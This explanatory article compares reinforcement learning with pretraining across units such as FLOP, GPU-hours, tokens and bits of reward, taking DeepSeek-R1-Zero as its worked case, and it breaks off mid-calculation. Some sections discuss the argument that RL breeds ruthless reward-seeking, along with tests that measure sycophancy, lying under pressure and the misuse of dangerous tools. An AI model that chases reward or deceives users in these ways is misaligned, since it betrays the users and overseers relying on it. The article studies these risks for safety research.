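# How to measure reinforcement learning against pretraining in language models

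## The two training stages and the argument that depends on their ratio

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes between the two, also trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller, chosen set of example outputs.

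Comparisons of these stages go back at least to 2016, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun told the NeurIPS conference that predictive learning was the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. Nathan Lambert, who writes and teaches on RL for language models, repeats the image in *Lecture 5* of an online course, but adds that RL may be more than the cherry in compute now that models work as agents. In other units it may still be very small. The choice of unit matters because some predictions about how AI systems will behave depend on the size of RL relative to pretraining.

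### One step of pretraining

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, uses the example "So long and thanks for", whose next word is "all". The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" might get 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, which here is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6.

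The model then moves to the next position, where its input is the true text, even if it would have produced something different. The training program averages the losses over all the tokens in a batch. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss. The optimizer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one optimizer step.

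Each token of text is used to adjust the model's score for every candidate word. In the toy case, the update raises the score of "all" in proportion to 0.56, the gap between its predicted probability and 1, and lowers the score of each of the other three words in proportion to that word's predicted probability. The target is always the token that appears in the text, so pretraining moves the model toward the distribution of what people write, including cruelty and bad arguments.

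### One step of reinforcement learning

RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the training settings for the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step takes 32 questions, and the model writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one, for a total of 512. The attempts differ because the model samples each token at random according to its own probabilities. A rule then scores each attempt on its result, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. For a mathematics problem, the rule compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek adds a second reward for the right layout, which the arithmetic below leaves out.

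A pass earns 1 and a fail 0. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares each score with the average for the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r is the rollout's score and A is its "advantage". Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one attempt passes, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from such groups. This kind of RL works only on questions where the pass rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is not too close to zero or one.

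The last part is the change to the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out its general shape, which for one token of one rollout comes to:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | preceding text)

The symbol π is the policy's probability of the token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct proof gets the same advantage as the decisive one.

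The formula becomes the pretraining update if a human passage replaces the rollout and A is 1 throughout. The two updates differ in where the text comes from and how much weight, positive or negative, each piece carries. Their similarity is part of why a common unit for the two stages looks attainable.

Most versions of the algorithm also restrain how far the policy moves. One method clips the update once a token's probability has moved far enough in the wanted direction. Another is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy, usually the base policy (the policy before RL). KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common as developers have moved to automatically checked rewards, and that many now switch it off. DeepSeek kept it for R1-Zero, with a small coefficient of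 0.001.

Pass-or-fail checks are only one source of reward. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a separate reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the later DeepSeek-R1. The dispute over ratios mostly concerns RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check tests only for success. Developers have sometimes chosen RLVR to get away from human habits. DeepSeek, for example, skipped SFT before training R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

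### What each token costs

Compute for both stages can be estimated by counting operations per token. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). Training also needs a backward pass, which adds four FLOP per weight through two more matrix products of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other carries the gradient back to earlier layers. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token trained on and 2 per parameter per token generated. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already counted training compute this way.

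Generating a token in an RL rollout takes 2 FLOP per parameter, scoring it with a reference model takes another 2, and training on it takes 6. A token that goes through all three therefore takes 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a token of pretraining text. Pretraining a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. One RL step with 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so it would take nearly 120,000 steps to match the pretraining compute.

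Two corrections to the rule matter particularly for RL. First, the rule omits part of the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on earlier ones, and the compute for that part grows with the length of the text. In a model whose internal vectors have about 8,000 entries, that part takes as much compute as everything else combined at around 64,000 tokens. That is long for a training passage, but DeepSeek raised the cap on R1-Zero's rollouts to 65,536 tokens late in the run, so the rule can understate RL compute. Second, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the active parameters should be counted.

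### The ratio argument

If pretraining teaches a model human patterns, and RL then rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would do it, the relative size of the two stages seems to help predict how much of those patterns will remain. They should largely remain if RL is small relative to pretraining, but a larger share of RL may remove them and leave a system that pursues its score and is only superficially human.

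Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a full version of the argument in July 2026. He holds that language models owe their abilities mostly to imitation (pretraining and SFT) and much less to RLVR. He compares RLVR to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest. He accepts that RLVR matters in practice, since it can turn a task that a model almost never completes into one that it usually does. His evidence is that an hour of processor time conveys far less information in RL than in pretraining, that models still write out their reasoning in readable language although little in the reward keeps it readable, and that AI companies still pay for human-made examples.

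Byrnes then turns to alignment, the question of whether a model's aims fit what people want. His rule of thumb is that abilities built by RL come with a ruthless pursuit of the reward, while abilities built by imitation come with behavior in the human range, including human faults. His example of the imitative kind is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says was trained without RL and misbehaved badly, but in a recognizably human way. Today's models have had both kinds of training, so he expects them to be mostly decent and occasionally ruthless, and he thinks they are. In his view, more RLVR makes models less nice, though he says it is unclear how quickly.

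That last admission matters because the ratio gives at best the amount of RL. The conclusion also needs the effect of each unit of RL, which nobody has derived from first principles. Byrnes infers from his own estimate that if RLVR is still a small part of training and has already produced visible reward-chasing, the coming increase is a bad sign. A small ratio can therefore be reassuring, because most of the model is still human in origin, or alarming, because so little RL had such a large effect. The argument also requires a step from ability to character, since Byrnes's evidence mostly concerns where abilities come from, and he uses his rule of thumb to connect it to how a model will behave.

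A reader disputed this step in a reply to Byrnes. The reader agreed that nearly all the information in a model comes from pretraining, but observed that most of it, such as which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, has no bearing on alignment. Goals, general reasoning and the ability to learn within a conversation might take very little information to specify. The reader noted that a complete RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. If RL mostly alters those abilities and goals, it could supply a tiny share of the information but most of what matters for alignment. The reader added that the human distribution is very wide and includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens, so staying close to it guarantees less than it seems to.

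Byrnes answered that pretraining is relevant to goals too. A model that has only been pretrained may well continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. If the model is connected to tools, the same expectation about what people do next becomes a purposeful action.

Some evidence supports the reader on the narrow point about information. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) shifted tendencies such as risk aversion up and down in six families of models by prompting alone. A written instruction is very short next to a pretraining corpus and changes no weights, so specifying a different character can take little information once a model has been pretrained. But the experiment also partly supports Byrnes, because an instruction can only call up a character that the model can already produce, and it stops working once someone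 removes it. Whether RL also calls up existing characters or builds new tendencies that imitation never supplied is an empirical question that the size of the RL stage doesn't settle.

### Units of spending and units of change

How large RL is beside pretraining depends on the unit, and the candidates differ by orders of magnitude. Some of them record what the developer spent, or what the training process took in:

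- Compute: the arithmetic performed, in FLOP, or processor time in GPU-hours, which also run while a chip sits partly idle.
- Rollouts: the number of complete attempts that the model generates, a count with no natural counterpart in pretraining.
- Tokens: the amount of text that the model processes, whether it comes from a corpus or from the model itself.
- Optimizer steps: the number of times the weights change, whatever the size of the change.
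- Bits of reward: the information that the scores give about which outputs succeed, at most one bit for each pass-or-fail score.

Others record what is different about the model afterwards:

- Weight distance: how far the parameters have moved between two points in training.
- KL divergence: how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have shifted from those of the base policy, in nats or bits, on some chosen set of prompts.
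- Behavior: how differently the model acts on the same test before and after.

Compute-equivalent gain belongs to neither list. It is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce a given measured improvement, so it expresses that improvement in terms of compute. One could also argue that no single ratio between the stages means anything.

The compute used in RL can be a poor measure of how much it changes the model. A group of 16 rollouts that all pass takes as much compute to generate as any other group of the same length, but it contributes no reward gradient. Sudalairaj and colleagues had the initial model attempt each problem eight times, dropped the problems it nearly always solved and most of those it never solved, and gave harder problems larger groups of rollouts. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of a standard method with 2.5 to 3.1 times less compute,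 including the preliminary attempts. A measure based on compute would assign their run less than half the influence of the standard one, though the two had about the same effect on accuracy in these tests. The tests covered only mathematics and science questions, however, and two equally accurate models may differ in character.

Only measures of change could therefore settle the ratio argument directly, and among these the argument is about behavior of a particular sort.

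### Dispositions and how to test for them

A disposition, such as honesty or reward seeking, is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analyses of dispositions usually name a stimulus condition and a characteristic manifestation. An older version of the entry gives the standard example of a glass vase, whose fragility implies that it would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it. The vase is fragile even while it sits undisturbed on a shelf. Likewise, a model disposed to deceive under pressure may go through thousands of ordinary conversations without deceiving anyone, so a tester has to supply the pressure.

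Researchers who measure dispositions in AI often call them propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast with capabilities informally: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the difference mathematical. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success rises steadily with ability:

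P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as harmful as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only when the propensity θ lies between l and u. For example, suppose a system that prefers red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200 instead, it would take a strong preference.

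A test of a model's disposition has to separate it from ability, because a model that gives a false answer may be dishonest or may not know the right one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many existing tests confuse the two, and that many reduce behavior to a single score that depends on which situations the test includes. Their items are easy enough that ability shouldn't be the limit. Each item has three options, one for each extreme of the tendency and a third that no strongly biased system should pick. Estimates from one such benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that they reflect the model and not only the test.

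The later battery by Romero and colleagues extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, and tests each in ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The scales are still rough. One language model wrote the items and recorded the range of tendencies for which each item's intended answer was right, and a second model judged that range without seeing what the first had recorded. On a seven-level scale, the two agreed exactly on about 30% of the items and were within one level of each other on 83%. Error of that size could easily hide a small shift in disposition between two stages of training.

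Other tests are closer to the behavior that worries people. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well models can describe their own conduct, measures sycophancy with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. After the model answers, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the score is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. Counting only initially correct answers removes much of the effect of ability. To measure honesty, the study takes statements on which the model has a clear belief when asked neutrally, adds a prompt that presses it to assert the opposite, and records how often it lies. It uses plain MMLU accuracy to control for capability. The study also finds that asking models about themselves, which is easier, produces generic answers.

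*PropensityBench* (2025) gives models access to dangerous tools, puts them under pressure, and measures what they would do rather than what they can do. It finds that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity, so smarter models are not inherently safer under pressure. This bears on Byrnes's step from ability to character. If capability and propensity vary more or less independently from model to model, we learn little about which stage supplied a model's restraint from knowing that imitation supplied most of its abilities. The evidence is indirect because it compares finished models, not the stages of training within one.

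A direct test would be to give one model the same items before and after RL, and to measure its capability separately each time. Testing before RL is awkward because a model straight from pretraining may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. The tester first has to use some SFT or a carefully built prompt, and either can shift the disposition being measured.

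## DeepSeek-R1-Zero measured in each unit

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test case for the units because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a published base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and documented both stages. Developers have put a far larger share of their compute into RL since the model's release in January 2025, so the percentages below describe one early run, not current practice.

Even this base model isn't entirely free of earlier RL. DeepSeek pretrained it on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which had been trained with RL. None of the units measures that indirect influence.

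### The published figures

The pretraining figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the RL settings from *DeepSeek-R1*. The processor time for RL comes from the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The learning rate scales each change the optimizer makes to the weights.

| | Pretraining | RL |
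|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | not published |
| Active parameters | 37 billion of 671 billion | the same |
| GPU-hours (H800 chips) | 2,664,000 | 101,000 |
| Batch | 3,072 sequences, rising to 15,360, of up to 4,096 tokens | 512 rollouts |
| Optimizer steps | not published | 10,400 |
| Learning rate | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run, falling to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Two of DeepSeek's figures for the RL data are inconsistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 for reasoning. The shares below depend on the numbers of steps and rollouts per step, so the inconsistency affects them only if one of those numbers is wrong.

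### Rollout length

The most important missing number is the average length of a rollout. DeepSeek plots it over the course of training but doesn't state a mean. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an early 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks AI development, reads about 4,000 tokens off the curve for the first 8,000 steps. Rollouts then became much longer when DeepSeek raised the cap at step 8,200. For the late stage there is only a rough guide: ARC Prize's *R1-Zero R1 Results Analysis* gives an average of 11,000 tokens for the finished model on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Those puzzles differ from the training questions. Weighting the two figures by steps gives

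(8,200 × 4,000 + 2,200 × 11,000) / 10,400 ≈ 5,500 tokens

The calculations below use 5,500 tokens per response, though anything from 4,000 to 10,000 seems plausible. Some of that length comes from the training algorithm, GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones, so a different algorithm might have produced fewer tokens from the same number of rollouts.

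### GPU-hours and FLOP

The GPU-hour share needs no estimates. DeepSeek ran 512 processors for about 198 hours, which agrees with its total of 101,000:

101,000 / 2,664,000 = 3.8%

Before the RL began, DeepSeek also spent 119,000 GPU-hours training the base model to handle longer texts. Counting these hours as pretraining lowers the share to 3.6%.

For FLOP, the rule of 6 per active parameter per token gives the pretraining total:

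6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The RL run produced 10,400 × 512 = 5.3 million rollouts. At 5,500 tokens each, that is about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens. DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism needs an unusual amount of arithmetic during generation. Epoch AI calculates that at these lengths it costs about as much as the rest of the model, which doubles the usual 2 FLOP per parameter to 4. The three parts of the RL run are then:

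- Generation: 4 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) = 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.13% of pretraining.
- Scoring by the reference model: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) = 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.07%.
- Updating the weights: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) = 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.20%.

Together they come to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining compute. Depending on rollout length, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.7%.

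Epoch AI's total was much higher, at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 19% of pretraining. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size, so Epoch AI used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each. This gave 65,536 rollouts per step, but the actual number was 512. Epoch AI called this assumption the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. Outside estimates of RL compute for undisclosed runs could be wrong by as much.

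### Why the GPU-hour share is larger

The GPU-hour share is nearly ten times the FLOP share because the processors did much less arithmetic per hour during RL. Dividing FLOP by processor time gives the rate for one GPU:

- Pretraining: 3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- RL: 1.3 × 10²² / (101,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Epoch AI takes the chip's peak to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so pretraining used about 23% of that peak and RL about 2.4%. Before DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, Epoch AI had judged a rate of 5% for RL unrealistically low.

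The way DeepSeek organized the run explains much of the gap. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, 16 for each GPU, and then split them into 16 batches for training. The run therefore had 10,400 / 16 = 650 rounds, averaging about 18 minutes each. A model writes a rollout one token at a time, and each round of generation lasts until its longest rollout is finished. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served the later R1 model to users, an average rollout takes about two minutes, but one that reaches the original cap of 32,768 tokens takes eleven. GPUs that finish early may be mostly idle until then. DeepSeek drafted tokens ahead to shorten this wait, but the speed it reached in training isn't public.

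Loading and unloading models also takes time. According to the supplement, the system unloads the policy after it generates rollouts, loads the reference model to score them, unloads that, and reloads the policy for training. Running the generated code against test cases is slow too, but DeepSeek overlapped it with other work.

Longer sequences take more processor time per token, even without generation. The stage that extended the base model's context used roughly five times as much processor time per token as ordinary pretraining. It trained on about 126 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. Most R1-Zero rollouts were far shorter than these sequences, so length can account for only a small part of the difference.

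### Tokens, steps and learning rates

The share of tokens trained on follows from the rollout estimate:

(2.9 × 10¹⁰) / (14.8 × 10¹²) = 0.20%

This counts every generated token once, since DeepSeek trained on each batch of rollouts a single time.

The number of pretraining steps has to be worked out from the batch sizes. A full batch holds 15,360 × 4,096 = 62.9 million tokens, if every sequence is full. DeepSeek increased the batch gradually over the first 469 billion tokens without describing the exact schedule, so the first line assumes an average halfway between the two sizes:

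- Steps while the batch was growing: (469 × 10⁹) / (9,216 × 4,096) ≈ 12,000.
- Steps at the full batch: (14.331 × 10¹²) / (62.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 228,000.

RL accounts for 10,400 of about 240,000 total steps, or 4.3%. Its share is much larger in steps than in tokens because an RL batch holds only about 2.8 million tokens, less than a twentieth of a full pretraining batch.

A plain count treats all steps as equal, although the pretraining learning rate was 73 times that of RL for most of the run. Multiplying the steps in each phase by their average learning rate corrects for this:

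- Warm-up from zero: 2,000 × (1.1 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.22.
- Constant rate, up to 10 trillion tokens: 162,000 × (2.2 × 10⁻⁴) = 35.6.
- Gradual decay over the next 4.3 trillion: 68,300 × (1.21 × 10⁻⁴) = 8.3.
- The last 500 billion, at two low rates: 5,300 × (2.2 × 10⁻⁵) + 2,650 × (7.3 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.14.

Pretraining adds up to about 44, and RL to 10,400 × (3 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.031, or 0.07% of the pretraining total. The RL total is still larger than the 0.019 from the last 167 billion tokens of pretraining.

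### Bits of reward

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so 5.3 million rollouts give at most 5.3 million bits. The separate reward for correct formatting could at most double that.

Pretraining has no reward, so the nearest counterpart is how much each token of text tells the model beyond what it had already predicted. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the base model's loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text, as 0.548 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, which is an assumption, that makes 2.2 bits per token:

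2.2 × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10¹³ bits

(5.3 × 10⁶) / (3.2 × 10¹³) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

RL's share is then at most about one part in six million, or one in three million with the layout reward. It is probably even smaller, because the pretraining figure uses the finished model's loss, and the loss was much higher early in training.

### The results together

| Unit | Pretraining | RL | RL as a share of pretraining | What is estimated |
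|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 240,000 | 10,400 | 4.3% | Early batch sizes |
| GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 3.8% | Nothing |
| FLOP, total | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% | Rollout length, cost of attention |
| FLOP, generation only | none | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 0.13% | The same |
| FLOP, update only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 0.20% | Rollout length |
| Tokens trained on | 14.8 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.20% | Rollout length |
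| Steps × learning rate | 44 | 0.031 | 0.07% | Early batch sizes |
| Bits of reward | 3.2 × 10¹³ | at most 5.3 × 10⁶ | at most 0.000016% | Bytes per token, loss over the run |

The largest share is more than 250,000 times the smallest. Uncertainty about rollout length changes the token and FLOP rows by less than a factor of two in either direction, so better documentation of the run would do little to narrow this gap.

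### What the training recipe cannot give

Weight distance, KL divergence and changes in behavior have to be measured on the two models themselves. Compute-equivalent gain also requires measured performance and an estimate of how performance grows with pretraining compute.

One published study, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), compared the weights of the two released models and found that 86.0% were the same before and after RL. It counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. The other 14% is still about 94 billion weights, and the count doesn't show how far they moved.

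The number format also affects this result. Mukherjee and colleagues worked with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are coarsely spaced. Near 0.006, the typical size of DeepSeek-V3's weights at the start of pretraining, neighboring values are about 3 × 10⁻⁵ apart, ten times the RL learning rate. A weight can therefore drift slightly during training and round back to its old value when saved. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test designed for this format and still finds that RL leaves many more weights unchanged than SFT does. In its comparisons of other models, though, the share of weights left unchanged by RL ranges from 38% to 80%.

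No one seems to have published the total distance between the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. The closest substitute is a set of measurements on other models. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports a relative weight change of 0.0006 to 0.0015 for runs that applied RL directly to a base model, and about 0.38 for long stretches of pretraining. RL's change would then be a few tenths of a percent of pretraining's, but it is unknown whether this ratio holds for a model of DeepSeek's size.

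The KL divergence for the pair also seems to be unpublished, and DeepSeek's training logs wouldn't give it directly. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the base policy. The small penalty coefficient is an even weaker guide to the total divergence, because the policy could move a little further from the base after each replacement.

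During RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words that signal reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. Neither change shows whether the model became more or less honest, because the first is a capability and the second is a habit of style. RL may not have created that habit, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already showed the "aha moment", a sudden reconsideration in the middle of a solution, which DeepSeek had presented as a product of RL.

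## The case for counting all compute

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but only about 0.4% as many FLOP. Developers and analysts usually compare the two stages in one of these units or in dollars, and they have good reasons for doing so.

Outsiders can often find or estimate compute. If a developer publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens, they can calculate the pretraining FLOP, and some developers also publish processor time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company is sharing with the public. By contrast, measuring KL divergence or changes in behavior requires access to the model both before and after RL.

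A developer can also add up the FLOP for pretraining, SFT, rollouts and weight updates, and express each as a share of the total. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose FLOP as their main unit for dividing a budget between the stages. They considered elapsed time a noisier measure because it also depends on how efficiently the hardware runs each stage.

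The most interesting reason to count all compute is that the split between pretraining and RL would reflect what the best-informed people believe about the value of each stage. Developers run experiments that outsiders never see, and they pay for the results. A rational developer would keep moving money from pretraining to RL as long as this improved the model, and would stop when the last dollar bought the same improvement in either stage.

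For years, it made little difference whether one counted all training compute or only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. That share has since changed a great deal, at least among developers who disclose it.

### What developers have disclosed

Most of the available figures cover post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and not RL alone.

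| Model | Compared with pretraining of the base model | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | SFT and RL, in GPU-hours | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | RL, in GPU-hours | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% | Post-training, as a share of "cost" | Developer's statement |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% | Post-training, unit not stated | Developer's statement |
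| Composer 2 | about 300% | Continued pretraining, SFT and RL | Employee's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | The same, as far as is known | Outside estimate |

The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It leaves out the RL used to train the R1 models, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 by training it on their outputs. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost is the 2,664,000 GPU-hours of V3's original pretraining, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as much as for V3. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train a specialist model for each of several domains, then used the specialists to produce data for the final model. The stated budget may or may not include training the specialists.

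The largest shares come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a 20-fold increase in RL on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and states that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL would have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor didn't disclose the compute used for pretraining or post-training, or name the base model.

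Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor employee Lee Robinson said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases this as a quarter of the "pretraining", while Digital Applied (2026), a technology site, describes a split of total compute. Cursor's share included more than RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a mix dominated by code, then did a short round of SFT, and then began RL. The report doesn't give the compute used at each stage.

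The figure for Composer 2.5 has weaker support. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, states as fact that 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own post-training and RL. Digital Applied attributes roughly the same number to an estimate by DataCamp, an online education company. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* contains no such split. It confirms only that the model starts from the same Kimi checkpoint and that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Since the base is unchanged, a rise from 75% to 85% would mean that Cursor's own compute nearly doubled, from 3 to 5.7 times that of the base. Such an increase is plausible, but the 85% figure is still an estimate.

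Cursor's compute shares are also weak evidence of how a developer would split compute if it had to pay for both stages. Moonshot had already paid for Kimi's pretraining, so Cursor could only decide how much to add. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and the split for that model would be more informative.

### Estimates for frontier models

The leading closed models matter most to the ratio argument, but their RL shares are mostly guesswork. Byrnes's post, for example, gives a figure of 20%. Byrnes had vaguely recalled a figure above 50% from a source he called unreliable. A reader replied that an AI model had guessed about 20%, based on public models and some inference, and Byrnes adopted that number but said the true share could still exceed 50%. Nobody in the exchange had data from a frontier developer.

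Even total training compute has been hard to guess. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

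McCandlish also clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training and RL, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The figure is therefore an upper limit on total training compute and doesn't show how much went to each stage. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind frontier models, pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Nesov nevertheless halved an earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the output of about 50,000 H100 processors to about 25,000. An estimate of RL's share depends on two such guesses, one for pretraining and one for RL.

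A share also doesn't show the absolute amount of compute. If a model used 10²⁶ FLOP in total and the 20% guess were right, its RL would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about six times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3 and roughly 1,500 times the RL compute of R1-Zero.

Kaplan argued more broadly that algorithmic progress has driven much of the recent gain in capabilities, so compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. This weakens the case for total compute more than the errors in outside estimates do. Better disclosure would fix those errors, but a FLOP of RL in 2026 may still improve a model far more than one did in 2024. RL's effect could therefore grow or shrink without a matching change in its share of compute.

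In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so better text prediction can't explain most of the gain, and RL is the obvious candidate. However, the compute behind the gain isn't public, and Anthropic obtained the scores with varying test settings.

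### From FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and SFT, but only 0.05 to 0.20 for RL, because RL involves so much text generation.

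Suppose pretraining takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and RL takes 3 × 10²³, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

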